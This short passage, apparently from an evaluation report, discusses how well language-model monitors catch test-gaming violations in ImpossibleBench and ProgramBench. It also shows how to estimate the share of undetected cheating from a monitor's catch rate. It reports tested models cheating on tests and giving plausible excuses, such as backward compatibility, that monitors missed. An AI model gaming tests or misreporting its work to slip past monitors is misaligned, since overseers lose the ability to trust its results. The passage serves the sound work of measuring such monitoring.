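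Language models can read far more logs than people can, but the models miss many violations. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass was a known violation, two Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In some of the missed runs, the model being tested had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild whole programs, nine model judges checked three of the stronger models for cheating when those models had internet access, and the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks.

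A tester who uses a model as the reader should therefore first measure what share of known violations it catches. If it catches half of them, raises no false alarms, and flags 10 out of 100 passes, then about 20 of the 100 are probably false.
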